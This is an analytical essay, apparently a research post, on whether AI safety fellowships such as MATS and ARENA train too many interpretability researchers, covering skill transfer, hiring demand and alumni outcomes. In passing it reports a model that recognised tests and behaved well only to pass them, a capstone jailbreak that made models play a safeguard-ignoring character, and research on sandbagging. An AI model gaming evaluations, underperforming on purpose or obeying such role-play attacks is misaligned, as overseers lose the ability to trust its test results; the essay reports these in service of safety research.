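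The plans came too late to have much influence on anyone's topic, because by the halfway point scholars already had a mentor and a project. A scholar who decided that interpretability was a mistake would have had about five weeks left and needed a new mentor. Money was also at stake, since MATS sometimes considered the grades when it decided who could stay for the extension, and many scholars reused parts of their plans in grant applications. Scholars therefore had a strong incentive to make a good case for the project they already had, and someone like Wentworth's Carol, who is good at finding justifications afterwards, might have scored very well.

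MATS also ran seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy that winter. The fourth was about how to prioritize AI safety research, which is what the critics want newcomers to think about. Attendance was the default, but the median scholar went to four of the seven. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 51 percent would have preferred fewer discussions and another 6 percent many fewer. One scholar said the reading and discussion took about half a day, which became harder to spare as deadlines approached. Another found the discussions too basic for people who already followed the field.

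MATS responded by making future discussions voluntary and reducing the number of weeks for summer 2024. This saved time for scholars who had already thought about these questions, but it let someone like Maya skip them.

Scholars' ratings of their own abilities suggest that the program as a whole helped them modestly. On a 10-point scale, they reported an average gain of 1.25 points in theory of impact, the smallest of four gains, behind research judgment (1.35), technical depth (1.53) and knowledge of the field (1.93). A scholar could also report a gain in theory of impact after finding a better reason to continue the same research.

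None of these results shows how many people changed their topic. The seminar feedback form came closest, because a score of 10 meant the seminar had significantly changed the scholar's research interests or priorities. The average score was 6.8, but MATS did not report how many scholars gave a 10. At ARENA in summer 2026, 18 of the 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the shift significant. ARENA did not report the direction of these shifts, so the 18 could include people who settled on interpretability as well as people who gave it up.

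MATS now also tests applicants' views on AI risk. Its summer 2026 application asked people to rank risks from AI, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the lists of applicants each stream wanted. Streams listed 3.8 percent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 percent of those in the highest-scoring fifth. MATS concluded that the question was an effective screen that took little effort and was worth keeping.

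The score is still only a modest predictor. When an applicant listed by at least one stream was paired with one listed by none, the listed applicant had the higher score about 65 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. The score also predicts whether mentors want an applicant, not whether the applicant will choose a useful topic. An applicant could rank the risks perfectly and still prefer interpretability to evaluations because they find it more fun.

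Wentworth doubts that training can solve the problem. He has tried to teach people to work on the hardest problems and has concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of someone with a physics doctorate. If he is right, better reasoning about impact would help most newcomers less than the critics hope, because they would recognize the important problem but be unable to make progress on it. The reviewer who defended tractability thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28 percent had a doctorate or were working toward one.

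A program that wants to influence the choice should raise the question before scholars commit to a stream. Nanda's training course that winter nearly did this. Its discussion groups covered topics such as "Is Mech Interp Useful?" before he had decided whom to keep. Jay Bailey, who took the course a year earlier and did not get a place afterwards, said it had helped clarify whether to pursue mechanistic interpretability in the long term. But everyone on the course had already applied to study interpretability with him. The same discussion might change more minds among people who have not yet applied to any stream, especially if mentors from other subjects took part.

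## The defense that interpretability projects teach general research skills

Someone who chooses interpretability only because it is fascinating may still become a much better researcher during a fellowship, and defenders of the training programs think this improvement matters most. A first project rarely changes a field, so most of its value lies in what the newcomer learns. If those lessons are useful throughout AI safety, the project's topic matters much less than the training.

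A commenter on Segerie's 2023 essay argued that even if mechanistic interpretability isn't useful in itself, it supplies endless puzzles for people learning technical work in machine learning. A MATS mentor from winter 2023–24 similarly said that people get good at research partly by spending time on it, even when some of that time goes into projects that fail.

This defense is stronger the more of the training carries over to other research. Suppose a fellowship gives a scholar 10 units of general research skill and 4 units of skill that is useful only in interpretability. If she then moves to evaluations, she keeps 10 of the 14 units, or 71 percent, so fairly little of her training was wasted. If the two amounts are swapped, she keeps only 29 percent.

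Even the favorable case gives no reason to prefer interpretability. If an evaluations project also teaches 10 units of general skill, a program could offer that project instead, and scholars who stayed in the subject would keep all 14 units. To justify interpretability's large share of the programs, defenders must argue that newcomers learn more from it than from the alternatives, or learn as much at lower cost.

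### Which skills carry over

| Skill | Practice in an interpretability project | Use in other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and findings specific to the field, such as known circuits | Constant | Little |
| Handling a model's internals | Constant | Some, where researchers have access to the internals |
| Designing controls and baselines | Frequent | Nearly all experiments |
| Distrusting a neat explanation | Frequent, but easy to neglect | All research |
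| Writing up results | About the same as in any project | All research |
| Training and fine-tuning models | Often little | Much of oversight and robustness research |
| Building tasks and software for AI agents | Little | Evaluations and control |

The best example of using a model's internals for work outside interpretability comes from safety testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behavior on the company's existing tests fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

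Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes repairing an evaluation as a job best done by mechanistic interpretability researchers, even though the aim was not to explain the model. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. The method that worked best was simple enough for a newcomer to learn in a short project, since it computed a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most people who evaluate commercial models do not have.

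Skill in designing controls transfers more widely. The DeepMind team thinks that choosing a precise edit to a prompt takes much the same care as designing a good patching experiment. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model resists being shut down because it misread an instruction can test this without access to the model's internals, by rewriting only that instruction and seeing whether the resistance stops.

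Interpretability also gives people many chances to notice when they have accepted an explanation because it is neat, but they don't always take them. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activity. The team later said this measure had taught it little about whether the method was useful. It learned more from practical tests. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. If experienced researchers can go for months without the right comparison, a ten-week project will not reliably teach a beginner to insist on one. The team also says the scientific mindset it values is hardly unique to interpretability.

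Daniel Tan, an interpretability researcher, is more doubtful that interpretability projects teach engineering skills. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (Tan, 2024) explains his move toward more empirical work on high-level questions, such as what goals a model has. In notes cut from that essay, he doubted that mechanistic interpretability had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. He had learned not to fool himself, to improvise, and to get to a first graph quickly. He found these habits very valuable but less concrete than the skills he lacked.

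Tan had also noticed a bad habit in the field: people tend to look for interpretability-based solutions to every problem and to treat new developments mainly as material for interpretability. If that is common, newcomers who move to another subject will have to unlearn some of what they learned. Tan pointed out that his doubts about the skills were based on a sample of one.

### The reply from a former ARENA organizer

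After Segerie counted 14 interpretability capstones at ARENA in June 2023, the person who had run the course objected strongly. The organizer wrote that capstones were mainly meant to give participants engineering skills and experience of working in a group, rather than to turn them into safety researchers or produce impressive results. The original plan did not push for safety projects. ARENA was following Redwood's example in this, since as far as the organizer remembered, every capstone Redwood had suggested for its second bootcamp was either mechanistic interpretability or unrelated to safety.

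The organizer said interpretability was popular because participants spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it, and because it seemed a good way to try out safety research and improve as an engineer. The organizer also doubted that it was taking people away from other safety topics. When ARENA asked participants how their views had changed, some had become more positive about mechanistic interpretability and some more negative, but they had much more uniformly become more positive about technical safety research as a whole. The organizer, who later joined Nanda's stream at MATS, had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over another kind of safety research.

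This is a good answer to anyone who reads the 14 projects as 14 careers. It doesn't show that the capstones taught what they were meant to teach. O’Rourke and McDougall, in *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the same course, wrote that the organizers needed more standardized requirements for capstone reports in order to test independent research skill. They hoped to judge future projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and engineering. In 2023 they relied mostly on what participants said about themselves:

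- All 16 respondents agreed that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job, 14 of them strongly.
- Twelve of the 15 who answered a question about the capstone agreed that it had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it. Three were neutral.

The four capstones that most impressed the organizers suggest that interpretability was not the only possible choice. Three teams looked inside a network. One investigated why a maze-solving network pursued the wrong goal, another traced how information moves through a language model during long prompts, and the third looked for signs of truthfulness in a model's activity. The fourth team built an automated attack that gets a model to play a character who ignores the model's safeguards. The attack drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna 33B in tests covering 43 categories of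 misuse. That project needed no access to the models' internals and surely involved plenty of engineering. Several participants kept working on their capstones long after the course, so six weeks may not have been enough for results like these.

Participants' ratings of the teaching give interpretability some support. The chapter on transformers and interpretability had median ratings of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and well-structured material, compared with 7 and 6 for reinforcement learning and 7 and 5 for training at scale, which covered running large jobs on many processors. People who had come to learn about training at scale or reinforcement learning from human feedback felt they had learned only a little. O’Rourke and McDougall thought an important reason was that fewer people had tested those exercises beforehand. Interpretability was probably the best training ARENA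 could offer in 2023, but largely because someone had already written good material for it. The course was weaker on some of the engineering that Tan later found missing from his own training.

Not everyone who took the course stayed in interpretability. OpenAI hired one participant for its team evaluating dangerous capabilities, and several people left more interested in governance, which surprised the organizers.

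### Ratings of MATS scholars

MATS has better data on skills, but it did not break them down by research topic. Scholars in the winter 2023–24 program rated themselves at the start and end, and their ratings rose by an average of 1.53 points in technical depth and 1.35 in research judgment, or taste. On the taste scale, 5 meant that a person could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue a fruitful direction alone. The average gain in taste was a little under half the difference between those two scores.

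The research taste question is fairly general, but the depth question was about how strong scholars' technical skills were for their chosen research direction. Its example for mechanistic interpretability was how well they could use TransformerLens. An interpretability scholar could therefore report a large gain in depth after learning a tool that is of little use in evaluations work. Nobody rated a similar group of people who spent the winter elsewhere, so some of the gain in both skills might have happened without MATS.

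Mentors assessed 56 scholars and thought it likely that, within a year, 43 (77 percent) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference if they wanted to, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 9 could found a new safety research organization. These forecasts came from people who had chosen the scholars themselves, and they describe the scholars' ability without showing how much of it came from the program.

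Later publication records offer a partial check on the mentors' forecast. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* covers 51 people whose most recent MATS cohort was winter 2023–24 or its extension. By 2026, 33 of them (65 percent) had at least one recorded publication after the program. This was an easier standard than the forecast used, since any publication counted and people had about two years, but a smaller share met it. Some may not have wanted to publish, and the group doesn't match the 56 scholars exactly. Still, the 77 percent was probably too high as a prediction of what scholars would do.

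Mentors' ratings would also be a poor way to compare topics. In a separate analysis of later cohorts, MATS found that mentors who rated a scholar highly on one skill tended to do so on all of them, and that one general factor accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in ratings. A mentor who likes a scholar may rate everything about them generously. Mentors also use their own standards, so an 8 from an interpretability mentor may not equal an 8 from someone who works on oversight.

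The ratings are some evidence against one version of the defense, that interpretability is far better training than anything else. If it were, scholars' quality might have fallen when MATS roughly halved interpretability's share of places. But average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four programs from summer 2024 to the one that began in January 2026. This evidence is weak because mentors may adjust their standards to the scholars they have, and because the applicant pool was growing.

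MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. An unsigned analysis by MATS gives these counts for how the program had helped:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

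Alumni named skill more often than any other single answer in the table, but the written summary below it lists connections and résumés first and describes skill as less common. The summary would be right only if it combined the answers about contacts and credentials (connections, résumés and references), which total 75.

On either reading, alumni thought they had gained more than research training, and people can make connections and get a reference in any stream. The survey was also voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Other parts of the analysis look unreliable. For the most recent group, it counts all 18 respondents as working at a leading AI company and 94 percent as working at an AI safety organization, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

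### People who moved on

Individual careers show that people can move from interpretability to other work, but not how often they do. The alumni profiles on the MATS website include several such cases.

Jay Bailey is the clearest example. After taking Nanda's training course in winter 2022–23, he worked on evaluating leading language models at the UK's AI Security Institute. He is now at Arcadia Impact. In his profile, he credits MATS with giving him connections and motivation, and with teaching him a great deal about his mentor's subfield and alignment in general.

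Marius Hobbhahn published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability through MATS that same winter, including one on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again. He now runs Apollo Research, and says it almost certainly would not exist without MATS. His reason is that founders need to know and trust each other, and MATS let them get acquainted and see one another's work before they committed to anything. That has little to do with research skills, and he already had a doctorate in machine learning. A program without interpretability might have helped him just as much. Apollo also continued to work on the subject, and had an active interpretability team in 2023.

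Joseph Bloom stayed closer to interpretability. His team at the AI Security Institute still works on it, but also studies whether people can monitor AI systems and the risk of losing control of them. The team recently published research on auditing games for sandbagging, in which auditors try to catch models that deliberately underperform. His training in model internals plausibly helped with this problem, which matters a great deal for evaluations.

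Alumni from other subjects have changed direction too. Thomas Larsen worked with John Wentworth and Nate Soares, then founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project. Before MATS he was studying a difficult mathematical theory on his own because he liked mathematics. Johannes Treutlein, who went from MATS to a doctorate at Berkeley, co-wrote papers on conditioning predictive models and on rewarding honest predictions. He now works at Anthropic on stress-testing alignment. If people can move from theory to policy or to practical work at a company, the ability to change direction is not a special benefit of interpretability training.

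MATS chose to showcase these people, so they are probably more successful than most alumni. Nanda's count suggests that many of his best-known scholars stayed in the subject. In 2025 he reported that seven of them were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two were leading teams at the AI Security Institute. He had mentored about 50 junior researchers by then, and the count does not cover the rest.

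### Evaluations and model training as alternatives

An evaluations project can teach much of the same skepticism. Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can help with a cyberattack. It may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, refused to cooperate or underperformed on purpose. The newcomer has to design a control for each possibility, such as a harmless task of the same format and difficulty. This is as good an exercise in ruling out explanations as a patching experiment, and the newcomer also learns to write tasks and build the software that lets a model act as an agent.

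Interpretability projects have an advantage in teaching research skills because they give quicker and clearer feedback. ARENA's participants missed this kind of feedback in the evaluations exercises. A good mentor could supply some of it, but mentors' time is scarce.

A project that involves training models would teach the engineering that Tan missed, but more slowly. Nanda advises beginners in interpretability to aim for a new plot every few minutes. Even at one every ten minutes, someone working 80 hours over two weeks would make 480. If each training run takes six hours, one machine running continuously completes 56 in the same two weeks. The person who makes 480 plots has far more chances to find out they were wrong. But people learn more from some experiments than from others, and someone who waits six hours for a result has good reason to plan the experiment carefully.

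Mentors in different subjects also look for different strengths. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how applicants' scores affected their chances of getting onto a stream's list for summer 2026. The coefficients come from a logistic regression, so raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the change in the odds when a score rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between applicants:

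| Streams | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Odds × 3.2 | Odds × 1.1 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Odds × 0.9 | Odds × 1.2 |
| Control and oversight | Odds × 1.2 | Odds × 1.6 |

The estimates are rough because only 41 applicants made an interpretability stream's list. The written conclusions are again unreliable. They state that control and oversight streams counted mathematics strongly against applicants, but the table shows a slight effect in its favor. The figures also describe what mentors wanted in applicants, not what their projects taught. Still, they suggest that someone a mentor picked for mathematical ability, who then spent ten weeks on small models, might not be a control stream's first choice.

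### A comparison that would settle it

The easiest improvement would be for MATS to add each fellow's topic to its publication tracker. It could then take fellows with similar publication records before the program and compare how many in each topic later published on something else. Selection would still be a serious problem, because fellows choose their streams and mentors choose their fellows. A difference between topics could therefore come from the people or the mentors rather than the subject.

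Random assignment would deal with most of that. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* already includes one-week research sprints in mechanistic interpretability, in evaluations, and in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which everyone does in the same order. Organizers could instead draw lots for which sprint each person does first, then test everyone at the end of that week, before the groups have done the same sprints.

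The test should cover skills that all three sprints claim to teach. Participants could look for planted errors in a research report, design an experiment to decide between two explanations of a model's behavior, and write up a small result. They could also try to discover a hidden goal that researchers have trained a model to pursue. Some tasks should give access to the model's internals and others only to its answers, so that no group has an unfair advantage. The graders should not know who did which sprint.

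A single course would be too small to detect a modest difference. Suppose scores on a 10-point test have a standard deviation of 2 points, and organizers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point between two groups. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × (2² / 1²) = 64

Three groups would need 192 people in total, which is more than seven times the size of ARENA's latest course. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take only 16 people per group, and two courses could supply them. One week of training may not produce a difference that large, even if a full fellowship would. MATS could run a longer version with applicants willing to work on any of several topics, provided mentors accepted fellows assigned at random.

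## Whether programs trained more interpretability researchers than the field could use

A scholar's research skills, however general, do little for AI safety unless someone employs or funds the scholar to use them. Critics who say that the programs trained too many interpretability researchers may be making one or both of two independent claims. One is that more people trained in interpretability than could find jobs. The other is that an additional researcher would have done more good on another topic.

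Imagine a field in which 30 people have trained in interpretability, and measure the good that each does in a year in arbitrary units:

| Situation | Interpretability jobs | What the last trainee adds in interpretability | What the same person would add in evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a job | 30 | 4 | 7 |
| A third have no job | 20 | 5 | 3 |

If there are 30 jobs for the 30 trainees, everyone has work, but the last trainee would add 3 more units a year by moving to evaluations. Interpretability then has too many researchers, even though employers want all of them. If there are only 20 jobs, ten trainees have to live on savings or short grants. Suppose evaluations has no vacancies either, and these ten get more done alone in interpretability because small experiments on open models are cheap. Each would add 2 fewer units a year by moving, so they are working on the right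 topic even though the field has too few jobs.

If everyone the programs trained has a job, a funder should pay to train more people in evaluations. If a third have no job, it should fund more positions, or fewer trainees in every subject.

### Demand for experimenters in early 2024

In 2024 MATS set out to check a common claim, that AI safety was mainly short of research leaders. yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) drew on 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and others, and published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They found the claim only partly accurate, and divided researchers into three types:

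- Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Neel Nanda is one of their examples.
- Connectors come up with new research ideas and link theory to experiments. Buck Shlegeris and Alex Turner are examples.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best as managers and communicators, who multiply what others achieve.

Demand depended on the kind of employer:

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
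|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The large companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to work through it. Small organizations had usually formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test them. Few employers wanted more Connectors, although many MATS applicants hoped to become one. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

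On this evidence, interpretability projects prepared people for roughly the right role, since a newcomer who runs many quick experiments on small models is practicing an Iterator's work. But the interviews did not cover demand by research agenda, so an organization that wanted ten more Iterators may have wanted none of them for interpretability. The large companies also required very strong software development skills because their codebases are enormous, and a ten-week project on GPT-2 small is poor preparation for working on them.

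A commenter also pointed out that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The interviews could not measure demand at organizations that nobody had founded yet.

### Managers as the limit on hiring

Another commenter argued that if 100 people were already doing interpretability research, they would probably have taken most of the easy opportunities, so one more Iterator would add little. One of the report's authors replied that each of the interviewees' agendas could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. Many interviewees had said they wanted about 50 more Iterators, with ten Amplifiers to manage them.

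The same author estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so 100 Iterators would need 10 to 20 new managers. With only two new managers, a research agenda would have room for 10 to 20 Iterators, and the other 80 or more would have no supervisor, however many experiments were waiting. The author also thought that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector working together would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators. If so, as programs kept training the same kind of researcher, each additional one contributed less, even if the field had plenty left to do.

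A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the report's ranking for large companies. The team then considered managers its most important hire, and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. It had struggled to find anyone who had worked in research or engineering, enjoyed managing people and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The team member also thought the report had undervalued research engineers, and said that without them the team's recent search for features inside Claude 3 Sonnet would have been "completely, 100% impossible."

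The MATS author saw no conflict with the report, because a team needs several Iterators for each manager. For every new safety team at an existing organization, the author would train one or two Amplifiers and five to ten Iterators. They also guessed that MATS scholars who worked on evaluations, demonstrations, scalable oversight or control could become strong research engineers. Interpretability is missing from that list, even though the discussion was about an interpretability team. The omission may mean nothing, but it is consistent with Daniel Tan's doubts about how much engineering his interpretability work had taught him. Anthropic's team could therefore have had vacancies that many newly trained interpretability researchers were unable to fill.

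### Selective hiring by late 2025

MATS studied the question again in the last quarter of 2025, through 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. This time it reported that many talented junior researchers were entering AI safety but organizations could not absorb them. Senior people who could supervise others were scarce, and each could mentor only a few before the quality of the mentoring suffered. Organizations with money to hire therefore looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately. Some larger organizations instead had supervisors to spare but no permission to add staff.

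A bad hire wastes scarce supervision, so employers relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, more than on interviews or even publications. This helped former fellows, whose mentors had watched them work for months. But some employers found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials just for hiring, so that they could assess four or five times as many people, though less research would get done.

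These interviews are the best evidence that the programs trained more people than employers could hire. They cover junior researchers in general, because MATS again did not separate them by research agenda. Interpretability may have had a larger surplus because so many people had trained in it. Or its trainees may have done better than average, because a reference from someone as well known as Nanda helps a lot.

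The two sets of interviews are fairly consistent. In 2024, organizations wanted many more Iterators, provided they could find people to manage them. In late 2025, they still preferred Iterators for current work, but managers remained scarce, so they took on only those who needed little supervision. MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up, according to a reply to a reader who asked.

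### Interpretability vacancies in 2026

Job advertisements show what kind of interpretability researcher employers want, though most do not give the number of posts. Anthropic's shortage of managers had apparently eased by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), the team had no open positions for managers but was hiring research engineers and research scientists. Anthropic might have found the managers it needed or promoted its own researchers.

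Anthropic's undated advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* lists a salary of $315,000 to $560,000. The company wants people with a strong research record in any field who have also done some interpretability. A bootcamp or fellowship can easily provide the interpretability work, but the record takes years to build. A physicist with ten good papers and one interpretability project may therefore have a better chance than a recent graduate with three such projects. Anthropic has also advertised for an engineer to give interpretability researchers secure, convenient access to its most advanced models. Someone who had worked only on small open models would have little relevant experience for that job.

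There can be very few junior places. When Google DeepMind advertised for its applied interpretability team, the team was initially going to be Arthur Conmy and the new hire. Nanda's training course takes about 32 people at a time. Many of them are not looking for a job yet, and Google DeepMind is only one employer, but a few such courses could easily produce more applicants than a team of that size could hire.

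In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications across all of the Google DeepMind safety team's research areas and wrote that they were not looking for any one type of person. Some roles did not require research experience because they depend more on engineering. Interpretability researchers can apply, but they have to compete with people who trained in control, evaluations or ordinary machine learning.

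The same is true at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Joseph Bloom, the former interpretability fellow, leads the Model Transparency team. For its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* vacancy, which closed on June 7, 2026, the institute counted interpretability experience and programs such as MATS in a candidate's favor but required neither. It did require a record of relevant, high-quality work and the ability to direct AI agents and check what they produce. Someone who had spent two years on evaluations could meet those requirements just as well as an interpretability researcher could.

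Goodfire, a startup founded in 2024 to build products from interpretability, has funding from outside philanthropy. It raised $150 million in February 2026 and is now valued at $1.3 billion. According to TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, Goodfire had 25 openings in mid-2026. Twenty were in marketing, software engineering, sales, business operations and personnel, which leaves at most five in other categories, such as research. Goodfire's growth is therefore creating fewer research jobs than its valuation might suggest. The company has also offered beginners a fellowship, *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*, a mentored project of one or two months that may lead to a permanent job.

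### Where alumni went

If interpretability had far too few jobs, many of the people who trained in it would probably have left AI safety or gone without steady work. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which was in summer 2023, and 72 replied (46 percent). Of these, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4 percent) was working on making AI more capable. Two more alumni reported doing capabilities work, but too late to be included in these figures.

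Of the alumni surveyed, 54 percent had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. The 64 percent figure excludes people who never reached an interview, so it overstates how easily alumni found work.

It is hard to tell how many of the 29 percent who worked independently, about 21 people, did so by choice. Some wanted the freedom to pursue their own ideas. Others may have preferred a job, like the respondent who had applied for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. If nearly all 21 had chosen independence, the survey would show little sign of a job shortage, but if most had failed to find a post, the shortage would have been serious. Thirty-nine percent of all respondents said job recommendations would help them, which suggests a good number were still looking.

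MATS did not split these results by topic, and the survey covers people who trained before winter 2023–24, when interpretability reached its highest known share. In a later notice for its summer 2026 program, MATS said that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before 2025, including that winter's cohort, were working directly in AI safety or security.

That figure puts a rough limit on how badly the interpretability scholars could have done. If 80 percent of the winter 2023–24 cohort are still in safety, the same share as for earlier and later alumni, then 20 of every 100 scholars left the field. Of every 100, 44 worked on interpretability. Even if all 20 leavers came from that group, 24 of the 44, or 55 percent, would have stayed. If the leavers were spread evenly across subjects, 80 percent would have stayed. It is therefore very unlikely that hardly any interpretability scholars found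 a place in AI safety. But some of those who stayed may lack a secure job or have left interpretability for another subject.

Only ten respondents to MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 had most recently attended that winter's program or its extension. Nine of them said they worked at AI safety organizations. Ten people who chose to respond are weak evidence about the rest of the cohort, and the survey's employment figures are also unreliable.

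The number of jobs also depends partly on the alumni. MATS says that 10 percent of those who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety startups. At that rate, 100 alumni would include ten founders. If they worked in pairs and each startup hired six people, they would create 30 jobs. Alumni in the 2024 survey credited MATS with helping them start Apollo Research, Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. A program that trains capable founders can create some of the demand for its later graduates, which is an argument for accepting a few people who are better at running organizations than experiments.

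ARENA recorded what its 26 participants planned to do when they finished in summer 2026:

| Situation at the end of the course | Participants |
|---|---|
| Full-time AI safety job starting within four months | 6 |
| In at least one hiring process | 6 |
| Applying for AI safety jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply later | 5 |
| Going into a related field | 1 |

All six people with jobs had received their offers before the course began. Two of the six in hiring processes said the opportunity came from being at ARENA or in the shared London office that hosts it. Five weeks is too short to expect many offers, so the figures mainly show how many people were about to start looking. Without a follow-up survey, nobody can tell how many of the 14 who were in hiring processes or applying found a job. One participant asked whether ARENA should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given what employers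 now wanted.

### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Some of the best evidence on the value of an additional researcher comes from Nanda, who in July 2025 led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and was about to recruit more fellows. That gave him good reason to play down any oversupply, but he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that people should expect mechanistic interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed." He thought it attracted people as an intellectual puzzle and had better teaching materials than newer areas. The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, went slightly further than Nanda in a written summary, describing the subject as probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

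Nanda named AI control and model organisms as areas that were harder for newcomers to enter. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. He was also concerned that few people seemed excited about scalable oversight or about making models robust to attack. He advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected area. One of his former MATS scholars, Cody Rushing, had moved to full-time control research at Redwood, which Nanda thought was great.

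Applications to MATS about six months later support Nanda's view of where the crowding was. MATS's figures for summer 2026 give about 76 different applicants per interpretability stream, compared with 64 per stream on dangerous-capability evaluations and 48 per stream on control and oversight. The comparison leaves out Nanda's own stream and measures competition for training places, which is only indirect evidence of where another researcher would do the most good.

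Nanda still wanted more talented people to join interpretability. He considers AI safety as a whole far too small, so interpretability can be crowded compared with control and still have too few researchers. But the programs have a limited number of places each year, and a place given to interpretability cannot go to control. The comparison between subjects therefore matters more to them than the overall shortage.

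Nanda also thinks people in AI safety overestimate how easily researchers can move between subjects. He finds interpretability problems beautiful and is motivated by quick feedback, and he expects he would be much less effective in another field. Wiblin found it hard to believe that a newcomer could be extremely well suited to interpretability but not to control or oversight. Nanda admitted he had no experimental data. He thought the best junior interpretability researchers were far stronger than the decent ones, but that it was unclear how well their ability would carry over to another subject. Someone who stood out for drive and flexibility could probably succeed in most areas, he thought, while someone motivated by interpretability's quick feedback might find other work much less motivating.

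If so, personal fit is a good reason to keep some exceptional interpretability researchers where they are, but a weaker reason to give the subject a large share of all training places. Most newcomers would probably lose less by switching subjects. Nanda says they are also poor judges of their own fit, and he would like them to try several subjects and apply widely. He wants strong applicants in every area, including his own, because teams and mentors can take on only so many people each year.

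Nanda saw an imbalance within interpretability as well. He had once thought that completely reverse-engineering networks was the most important goal, but by 2025 he thought too many researchers were still pursuing it. He was more optimistic about modest projects, such as using an open model's internals to find out why it behaves badly. Programs could correct this imbalance by changing the projects they offer, without moving anyone out of interpretability.

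### Research agents and junior researchers

AI agents can now do some of the research that fellows used to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

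Projects like these would have suited a new fellow, because the models are small and a score shows whether an idea worked. The experiment was not about interpretability, but a beginner's patching exercise also gives an agent quick, numerical feedback. The qualities that made interpretability convenient for newcomers probably also make its simpler experiments easy to automate.

Employers had begun to expect something like this before the experiment. Organizations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought they would need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments, although hardly anyone had wanted more Connectors in 2024.

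Agents have not made senior people less important. Some teams at AI companies already let agents build entire software features, and senior engineers got much better results from them than junior engineers did. Senior engineers noticed when the code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the agent's code, and others later had to rewrite it.

Agents also take up time that senior researchers could spend supervising juniors. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week for supervision. A junior who runs experiments needs two of those hours, while agents doing the same amount of work need one. The senior researcher could supervise five juniors or get twice as much done with agents, so even an unpaid junior would be a poor use of the time. But if a different junior could check the agents' work so well that the senior researcher needed only half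 an hour for the same output, hiring that person would double what the team could do in ten hours with agents alone.

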